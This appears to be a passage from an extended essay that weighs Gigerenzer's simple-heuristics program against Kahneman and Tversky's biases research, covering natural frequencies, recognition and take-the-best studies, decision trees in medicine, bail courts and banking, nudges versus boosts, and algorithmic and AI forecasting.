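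Kahneman and Tversky replied that even with the urn, the answers for all six descriptions departed from Bayes' rule in the direction that representativeness predicts. They cited several other experiments with real random draws that had the same result. They also described a study by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower in which participants diagnosed 250 patients one at a time, with feedback. One disease was three times as common as the other, yet participants afterward judged how often each symptom went with each disease as if the two were equally common. This result counts against Gigerenzer's view that people handle frequencies well when they learn them case by case. Both sets of experiments fit Kahneman and Tversky's summary that people generally underweight stated base rates but do not ignore them.

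Overconfidence also depends on the question asked. In Ruth May's study of psychology students, average confidence in single answers was 81%, while 72% of the answers were correct. But when the students estimated what percentage they had got right, they said 63%, which was as far below the true figure as their confidence in single answers had been above it.

Some findings from the heuristics-and-biases program have also failed to replicate. Gigerenzer reports that his group made the only attempt to replicate Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 study of letter frequencies, a standard example of the availability heuristic, and found no systematic bias.

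### Natural frequencies

The strongest evidence that wording matters comes from problems about medical tests. Suppose that 1% of women in a screening program have breast cancer, that the test is positive for 90% of women with cancer, and that it is also positive for 9% of women without it. What is the probability that a woman with a positive test has cancer? Bayes' rule gives

(.01 × .9) / (.01 × .9 + .99 × .09) ≈ .09

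When David Eddy gave 100 physicians a problem with similar numbers, 95 of them answered about 75%, ten times too high.

Natural frequencies express the same facts in the form of counts from one population. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of these test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, about 89 also test positive. The proportion of women with positive tests who have cancer is therefore 9 / (9 + 89), or about 9%. Nobody has to multiply by the base rate, because the number of true positives already reflects how few women have cancer.

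Other kinds of frequencies do not have this advantage. Gigerenzer (1996), in *The Psychology of Good Judgment*, points out that restating each rate per 1,000 does not simplify the calculation. The statement "900 of 1,000 women with cancer test positive" omits how rare cancer is, so the reader must add that information back into the calculation.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, tested students on 15 Bayesian reasoning problems. The share of Bayesian answers was 16% when the problems used probabilities, and 46% and 50% in two versions that used frequencies. Later studies found lower rates. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs put the average at 4% correct with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, so most people still got the wrong answer even when the format helped.

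Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many participants given problems in natural frequencies turned the counts back into probabilities and then failed at the harder calculation. Weber and colleagues think school is partly responsible, since German mathematics classes teach probabilities and rarely natural frequencies, and people tend to stick with a method they have practiced even when an easier one is available.

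Gigerenzer and Hoffrage wrote in *Overcoming Difficulties in Bayesian Reasoning* (1999) that the benefit was no longer in dispute, though its cause and limits were. Gigerenzer's explanation is partly evolutionary. He argues that the mind's methods of inference work on counts because, for most of human history, people met risks as cases they could count. The rival explanation is that the format makes nested sets visible. A reader can see that the 9 women are part of the 98, just as a reader of the heart attack problem can see that the older men are part of the whole group.

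The evolutionary and nested-sets accounts are hard to separate, because natural frequencies are by definition counts of nested groups. But Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, take the evolutionary account to mean that people process natural frequencies easily and automatically, and the nested-sets account to mean that people have to analyze them. They found that differences in how people think predict who solves the problems. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that the frequency format mainly helped those who were good with numbers.

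Both results fit the nested-sets account better. So does the finding in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) that the advantage of natural frequencies shrinks when both versions of a problem come with a diagram. The practical advice holds under either account, but the failure rate is hard to reconcile with an evolved skill that only needs the right input.

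### Do people rely on recognition alone?

The recognition heuristic predicts that people who recognize only one of two cities will ignore everything else they know about the one they recognize. In Goldstein and Gigerenzer's experiments, the typical participant chose the recognized city in over 90% of such pairs.

People's choices can agree with the recognition heuristic even when they aren't using it, because they often know something else about a city they recognize, such as that it has a big airport, and this knowledge usually favors that city too. Castela, Kellen and colleagues (2014), in *The impact of subjective recognition experiences on recognition heuristic use*, mention an experiment by Ben Newell and Duncan Fernandez in which people chose a recognized city more often if they knew it had a major-league soccer team. Someone who followed the heuristic strictly would have ignored the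 team.

Benjamin Hilbig, Edgar Erdfelder and Rüdiger Pohl built a model, the r-model, to separate the two. It assumes that a person relies on recognition alone with probability r and otherwise uses knowledge, which is right with probability b. If the recognized city is larger with probability a, the expected share of choices that agree with the heuristic is

r + (1 − r) × [b × a + (1 − b) × (1 − a)]

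The part in brackets is how often someone who uses knowledge chooses the recognized city anyway. If a is .8 and b is .65, it equals .59, and a person who uses the heuristic for only half of the pairs will still agree with it in about 80% of them. A person who agrees with it in 90% of pairs would be using it in about 76%. Researchers can estimate b from pairs in which the person recognizes both cities, which leaves r as the unknown.

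Castela and colleagues fitted an extended version of this model to 16 sets of data on city sizes. On average, people relied on recognition alone in 77% of pairs when they said they knew more about the recognized city, and in 57% when they merely recognized its name. The first figure should be lower if people used extra knowledge instead of the heuristic, and the two should be equal if they ignored that knowledge. Castela and colleagues propose that people go by how strongly a name registers in memory, and cities they know something about register more strongly. A version of the model based on this idea did best in 12 of the 16 data sets.

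These estimates depend on the assumption that people's knowledge is as accurate when they recognize one city as when they recognize both. If knowing a lot about a city is a good sign that the city is large, the 77% may include some reasoning from knowledge. Recognition still seems to decide a large share of these judgments, though not as conclusively as Goldstein and Gigerenzer described.

### Do people take the best?

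Arndt Bröder tested whether people use take-the-best in four experiments with 210 participants, published in 2000. The first ruled out the idea that everyone uses it. Bröder then classified participants individually, and up to 28% in the second experiment and 53% in the third appeared to follow the rule. In the fourth, having to pay for information led more people to use it.

Ben Newell and David Shanks tested whether people stop searching at the first cue that distinguishes two shares, as the take-the-best rule requires. Participants bought cues about companies before predicting which share would do better. They bought fewer when cues cost more, but many kept buying after they had enough to decide. In two related experiments with Nicola Weston, most participants used little information, but only a third followed the whole rule, from the order of search to the final decision.

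Volz and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same*, read this literature more favorably. They cite Bröder's later work as strong evidence that many people follow take-the-best where it suits the environment, particularly when they must retrieve the cues from memory. They add that experts use simple search and stopping rules more often than novices do. Both readings can be true, because a rule that half of participants follow under favorable conditions describes how some people reason but is a poor universal theory. When participants must pay for cues, stopping early also makes sense under any theory, including the optimizing one that Gigerenzer rejects.

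Take-the-best needs little information, so time pressure should favor it. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017), in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, tested this by telling people which rule to use, so their results concern how hard the rules are to carry out, not how often people choose them. Participants saw seven economic indicators for two countries, marked with checks and crosses in a new order each time. One group had to apply take-the-best, and the other had to pick the country that won on more indicators (tallying).

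The tallying group was faster, and a two-second limit hardly affected how accurately it followed the rule. The take-the-best group was slower and did much worse under the limit, because finding the most important cue on a shuffled list takes time and attention. In a second experiment, Bobadilla-Suarez and Love changed the display so that the most important cue was easy to find and adding was hard, and the result reversed. Using fewer cues therefore saves time only when the right cue is easy to find.

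### How people choose among heuristics

If the mind has a toolbox of heuristics, it needs some way to select the right one for each problem. Critics regard how this selection works as the largest gap in the theory, because a researcher who can pick a heuristic after seeing the data can explain nearly any behavior. Gigerenzer had made much the same complaint about representativeness and anchoring.

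People rely on recognition more when it is a better guide to the answer. *Within-person adaptivity in frugal judgments from memory* (Filevich, Horn and Kühn, 2017) describes an experiment by Pohl with Swiss cities. When people judged which of two cities was larger, the recognized city was the correct answer 86% of the time, and people relied on recognition in 66% of their judgments. When they judged which city was farther from or nearer to Interlaken, recognition was correct only 51% of the time, close to chance, and people relied on it in only 8% of their judgments. Across 43 studies and domains, the average rate at which people chose the recognized option correlated at .57 with how often that option was correct.

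Within a single topic, people whose recognition is a better guide do not rely on it more, and people are poor at judging how valid their own recognition is. Filevich and colleagues suggest that people have a rough sense of where recognition is informative, such as for city sizes, but do not track how well it works for them personally.

Volz and Gigerenzer offer brain scans as evidence that people evaluate the recognition heuristic before using it. In a 2006 study, a region at the front of the brain was more active when participants judged which city was larger than when they only said which one they recognized. Volz and Gigerenzer interpret this activity as a judgment about whether recognition fits the task. The scans are weak support for this interpretation because only the first task requires an inference about size, which could also explain the difference in activity.

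Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto proposed in 2006 that people learn which strategy to use from the rewards it brings. In their theory, each strategy has an expectancy, and the chance of choosing it is its share of the total expectancy. If take-the-best has an expectancy of 30 and a weighted sum of all cues has 10, a person uses take-the-best 75% of the time. If take-the-best then earns a reward of 10, its expectancy rises to 40 and its chance of use to 80%. Participants who got feedback moved toward whichever strategy earned the most in their environment, whether that was take-the-best or weighing all the cues.

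The theory makes selection testable, but only for people who get repeated feedback on a known set of strategies. It does not explain where the strategies come from or what a person does when she first meets a problem. Michael Lee and Tarrant Cummins had already suggested in 2004 that people may not select among separate strategies. On their account, people always collect evidence until it passes a threshold. If the threshold is low, they stop at the first useful cue, which looks like take-the-best, and if it is high, they use every cue. Researchers would then need to explain how people set the threshold instead of how they choose a heuristic.

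In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) object that the theory of ecological rationality relies on researchers to design each heuristic by hand, and they present a computer model that doesn't require specifying any heuristics. They asked a large language model to invent everyday prediction problems, such as judging whether a food is healthy from its sodium, fat and protein, and to supply the numbers. They generated about 10,000 problems for learning numerical relationships and about 10,000 for learning categories, and checked that the statistics resembled those of real data sets. Then they trained a neural network on the problems until it could learn a new one from a few examples.

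The network was not trained on human answers, yet it made some of the same mistakes as people. About 75% of the numerical relationships in the invented problems were straight lines, mostly sloping upward. Like people, the network learned rising lines more easily than falling ones, and its estimates were too low when it had to extend a line beyond the examples. Across 15 experiments on numerical relationships, categories and decisions, it predicted individual human responses better than several established psychological models.

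These results support one half of Gigerenzer's theory, that human judgment is adapted to the statistics of ordinary problems. They do not support the other half, the toolbox of simple rules, because the network approximates Bayesian inference and has no separate heuristics to choose from. But they do not rule out the toolbox either, because a model can predict people's answers without going through the same steps, and a person who stops at the first good cue may often give the same answer as a network that uses every cue.

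## Evidence from practice in medicine, courts, finance, public policy and forecasting

Simulations and laboratory experiments cannot show whether simple rules improve decisions in hospitals, courts and banks. Much of the applied work uses fast-and-frugal trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions that allow a decision after each answer. Some trees describe how professionals already decide and others predict outcomes, but neither kind of result shows that using a tree improves anyone's decisions.

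### Fast-and-frugal trees

Todd and Gigerenzer open their account of simple heuristics with a tree that the statistician Leo Breiman and his colleagues built to pick out the heart attack patients in most danger:

1. If the patient's lowest systolic blood pressure over the first 24 hours was below 91, class him as high risk.
2. Otherwise, if he is younger than 62.5, class him as low risk.
3. Otherwise, class him as high risk if he has sinus tachycardia (a fast heartbeat) and as low risk if he doesn't.

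The tree classifies a 50-year-old with normal blood pressure and a racing heart as low risk because of his age, before the doctor considers his heartbeat. As in take-the-best, later cues cannot overturn earlier ones. The direction of the early exits also determines which mistakes a tree makes. Each of the first two questions can exit to "high risk" or "low risk", which gives four possible patterns. If both exit to "high risk", the tree misses the fewest patients in danger but raises the most false alarms.

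Breiman's tree was more accurate on past patients than some complex statistical methods. It is easy to use, but a computer had to search through many measurements and possible cut-offs to build it. Todd and Gigerenzer admit that constructing such trees can take heavy computation. They introduce this one with the example of a man being rushed to the hospital, but the tree uses his lowest blood pressure over 24 hours, which a doctor cannot yet know when he arrives.

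Lee Green and David Mehr worked with doctors at a Michigan hospital who were sending about 90% of patients with chest pain to the coronary care unit. They gave the doctors a chart of about 50 probabilities for calculating each patient's risk. The doctors' decisions improved and stayed better after the chart was taken away, apparently because the doctors had learned which signs mattered. Green and Mehr then built a decision tree from those signs. A patient with a certain change in the electrocardiogram goes to the unit. Without that change, a patient whose main complaint is not chest pain goes to an ordinary bed, and the rest go to the unit only if they have at least one further warning sign.

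Applied to the hospital's past cases, this tree would have sent more of the patients with real heart trouble to the unit than the doctors did, and fewer of the others. This is again a prediction from old data. The improvement that Green and Mehr saw on the wards followed the introduction of the chart, so it does not show that the tree improved care.

Mandeep Dhami used decision trees to describe decisions rather than recommend them. She observed several hundred bail hearings in two London courts, where magistrates could release a defendant unconditionally, impose conditions or order custody. The law expects them to consider factors such as the seriousness of the offense and the defendant's ties to the community. In one court, a tree with three yes-or-no questions predicted 92% of the decisions in hearings that Dhami had set aside for testing. It predicted a restrictive decision if the prosecution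 had opposed bail or asked for conditions, if a previous court had imposed conditions or custody, or if the police had done so. A similar tree predicted 85% of decisions in the other court, and both trees did better than a model that weighed all the evidence.

Dhami called this passing the buck. Her study did not measure whether the decisions were right, but it shows how a rule can fit its environment in an undesirable way. Magistrates soon hear about defendants who abscond on bail, but they almost never learn which defendants in custody would have turned up for trial. Following the police and the prosecution therefore protects magistrates from blame, regardless of how it affects defendants.

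In finance, economists at the Bank of England and members of Gigerenzer's group built decision trees to identify the large banks that failed in the crisis of 2007 to 2009. One tree started with the leverage ratio, a bank's capital divided by its total assets, and flagged a bank if the ratio was below 4.1%. Regulators had trusted risk-weighted ratios more, which give less weight to assets that look safe. In *Taking uncertainty seriously*, which the Bank published in 2014 and a journal in 2021, Aikman, Galesic and colleagues found that simple indicators often predicted failure better than complex ones and trees did about as well as regression.

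Gigerenzer later described the work as finding that simple heuristics "dominate" more complex models for setting capital requirements when data are limited and extreme losses are common. The 2014 abstract has the weaker wording "can sometimes dominate". The results for the trees also come from past data, all of it from one crisis. Using such a tree in regulation would change its environment, because a bank that knows about the 4.1% threshold has a reason to arrange its books to pass.

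### Nudges and boosts

Governments have drawn on the heuristics-and-biases program mostly through nudges. A nudge steers behavior by changing how a choice is presented, without banning any option or changing its price much. For example, a government can have workers enrolled in a pension plan unless they opt out. Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff argued for an alternative, the boost, which teaches or supports a skill that people can use for their own ends, such as turning the probabilities on a medical leaflet into natural frequencies.

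Part of their argument is that a nudger has to know what people want, or at least what is good for them, and has to be someone the public can trust with that power. Someone who boosts can leave the goals to the citizen. Boosts require people to be willing and able to learn, so Hertwig accepts that nudges may suit those who are not. The two approaches also lead to different predictions. When a government withdraws a nudge, behavior should tend to slip back, but the effect of a boost should last.

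Gigerenzer's best-known boost is his training for doctors. About 80% of the roughly 1,000 gynecologists he has taught in continuing education could not at first interpret a positive mammogram, but almost all could after an hour's training in natural frequencies. In one session with 160 gynecologists, only 21% initially chose the best of four answers, which was that a woman with a positive test had about a 10% chance of cancer. Most of the others chose 81% or 90%. After the training, 87% chose the best answer.

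These are large gains from one hour of teaching, but the test was taken right after the lesson. In a 2001 study of students, Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer found little or no loss of such learning up to 15 weeks after training. These results don't show whether the gynecologists went on to advise patients better.

Gigerenzer makes a similar distinction when he criticizes nudges. Countries where everyone is an organ donor unless they opt out have many more registered donors, which advocates of nudging have cited as a success, but a comparison of 17 such countries with 18 opt-in countries found no difference in actual donations. A study of five countries that switched to opting out also found more potential donors but no more donations. Spain, which has the highest donation rate, raised it by paying hospitals for the necessary facilities, organizing a transplant network and training staff to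 talk with families. Just as more registered donors did not lead to more transplants, more correct answers about mammograms might not lead to better care.

Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined 212 studies of nudges and found a small-to-medium average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. They also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with disappointing results tended to go unpublished. Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected for this bias and got an average of 0.04, with an interval that reached down to zero. Gigerenzer summarizes their result as no benefit of nudging in any domain. That is fair for averages, but Maier's team also found that effects varied a good deal within most domains and said that some nudges may work. Other critics replied that an average over interventions as different as pension defaults, calorie labels and reminder letters means little.

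Large field trials avoid much of this problem. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the records of two American "nudge units", which had run 126 randomized trials on 23 million people, including trials that were never published in a journal. The nudges raised the desired behavior by an average of 1.4 percentage points, about a sixth of the 8.7-point average in trials from academic journals. An extra 1.4 points can still be worthwhile if the nudge is a sentence in a letter the agency was going to send anyway.

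No comparable set of records exists for boosts. Stefan Herzog and Hertwig's 2025 review describes boosts for understanding risk, managing money and judging information online, but it surveys methods and doesn't give a pooled estimate corrected for missing studies. The closest such estimate comes from financial education, where Tim Kaiser and colleagues combined 76 randomized trials and found gains of about 0.2 standard deviations in knowledge and 0.1 in behavior. These gains remained after correction for publication bias. Financial courses are usually longer and broader than the boosts Hertwig has in mind.

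The evidence that boosts last is mixed. In a four-week study on three hospital wards, a nudge at first improved nurses' hand hygiene more than a short lesson in risk did, but the lesson's effect held steady for a week afterward. The small number of wards and the short follow-up limit what this study can show. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported in 2025 that the effect of training people to spot manipulation in the news fades as they forget the training, sooner for games than for texts and videos, and that reminders help. Some boosts therefore need reinforcement, which makes them less different from nudges than the theory suggests.

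In newer work, researchers look for rules worth teaching. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Simple Heuristics in the Real World* describes a 2026 study of food choice by Hertwig and others. Rules based on seeking good nutrients led to foods that were also richer in other vitamins and minerals, whereas rules based only on avoiding sugar or salt did little for overall nutrition. This supports teaching the first kind of rule, though it will improve diets only if shoppers remember and follow it.

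### Formulas against experts

A government or company can also let an algorithm make the decision. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the predictions of clinicians with those of statistical formulas, and the formulas matched or beat the clinicians in nearly all of them. A later review by William Grove and colleagues covered 136 studies. The formulas did clearly better in 63, the two were about equal in 65, and the experts did better in 8. Robyn Dawes showed in the 1970s that even a crude formula that just tallied the relevant cues was often enough to match or beat the experts, provided that a person who knew the subject had chosen the cues.

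Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein used these findings in *Noise* (2021). They define noise as unwanted variation between judgments that should be the same. When they had underwriters at one insurance company price the same cases, two underwriters typically differed by 55%, while executives had expected about 10%. Even a crude formula removes this source of error, because it always gives the same answer to the same case.

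Gigerenzer argues that complex algorithms excel in stable, well-defined settings with plenty of data, such as chess, while simple rules and human judgment remain competitive where the future may not resemble the past. He made a similar point about predictive models in a 2021 talk, adding that researchers should test both complex and simple models on a new population, not just on held-back cases from the old one.

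This claim mixes two comparisons, simple against complex and human against machine. Meehl's and Dawes's simple formulas predicted better than people in unstable fields such as psychiatric prognosis, which supports Gigerenzer on simplicity and Kahneman on machines. *Human and Artificial Decision Making* (Katsikopoulos, 2024) treats the two as one subject and notes that heuristics use few cues, as some machine-learning models do by design. Machines can also run heuristics directly. *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (Fu and Sridharan, 2026) describes a simulated household assistant that combines logical reasoning with simple heuristics to work out which object a person means. It did better than systems that relied on a language model.

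The reliability of human judgment remains in dispute. Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein agreed in 2009 that people develop trustworthy intuitions only where the environment is regular and gives them feedback. Gigerenzer expects human judgment to hold up against complex algorithms in irregular environments, where Kahneman trusted it least.

### Influenza and repeat offending

Gigerenzer's favorite case is Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate from people's searches the current share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. It missed the swine flu of 2009, which arrived out of season. Google's engineers revised it and added search terms, but it then overestimated flu for most of two years. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015. Katsikopoulos, Gigerenzer and colleagues compared it with a one-line rule that takes the most recent count available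 from doctors and assumes that nothing has changed. Over the life of the project, the rule's average error was about half that of Google's system.

Google Flu Trends was a weak comparison, though, because it ignored doctors' latest counts. David Lazer and colleagues showed in 2014 that combining those counts with Google's estimates did better than either alone. A year later, Shihao Yang and colleagues built a model that used both search data and recent counts and updated itself every week. It beat both Google's system and the no-change rule. The case shows that recent data are valuable when conditions change, and that complex models can use them too. *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), by Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, classifies the no-change rule as "psychological AI", the idea of giving machines heuristics that people use.

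American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested it on records from Broward County, Florida, and found that it was right about 65% of the time. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions was right 67% of the time. Volunteers recruited online, who read a short description of each defendant, were right about 62% of the time on average and 67% when their votes were pooled.

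COMPAS collects up to 137 items about a person, so critics took this result as evidence against complexity. Its maker replied that the risk score uses only six of them. In either case, the extra information did not improve accuracy. The finding that people and algorithms were about equally accurate was less secure, because the volunteers were told after each case whether they were right, and judges are not. When Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues removed this feedback in 2020, or gave both people and algorithms more information about each defendant, the algorithms usually did better. These results support simple formulas but not unaided human judgment.

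### Forecasting world events

Elections, wars and company decisions are the sort of large world where Gigerenzer expects complex algorithms to struggle. A forecasting question has a short list of possible answers, but nobody can list everything that might lead to each one. Until recently, people had the better record. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that he has changed his mind.

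In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that no AI had won it before. Metaculus also runs a separate comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero is a tie:

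| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The best individuals still had an edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. But professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots also mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on another benchmark, comparing AI models with people who had outstanding forecasting records.

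These results count heavily against Gigerenzer's claim that people predict better than complex algorithms in an unstable world. Language models are among the most complex prediction methods ever built, and they now match skilled people at predicting events there. The results bear less on his claim that simple rules also beat complex methods in such a world. The Metaculus teams were not competing against a rule such as "assume that nothing changes", and a bot that begins with how often similar events have happened is itself using a simple rule.

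Gigerenzer could fairly object that tournament questions are more clearly defined than most decisions, because someone has already chosen what to ask and what counts as an answer. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional questions and asks how far this extends to other kinds, including conditional questions such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. A government choosing between policies needs answers to conditional questions, but these are harder to score because only one of the policies is tried.
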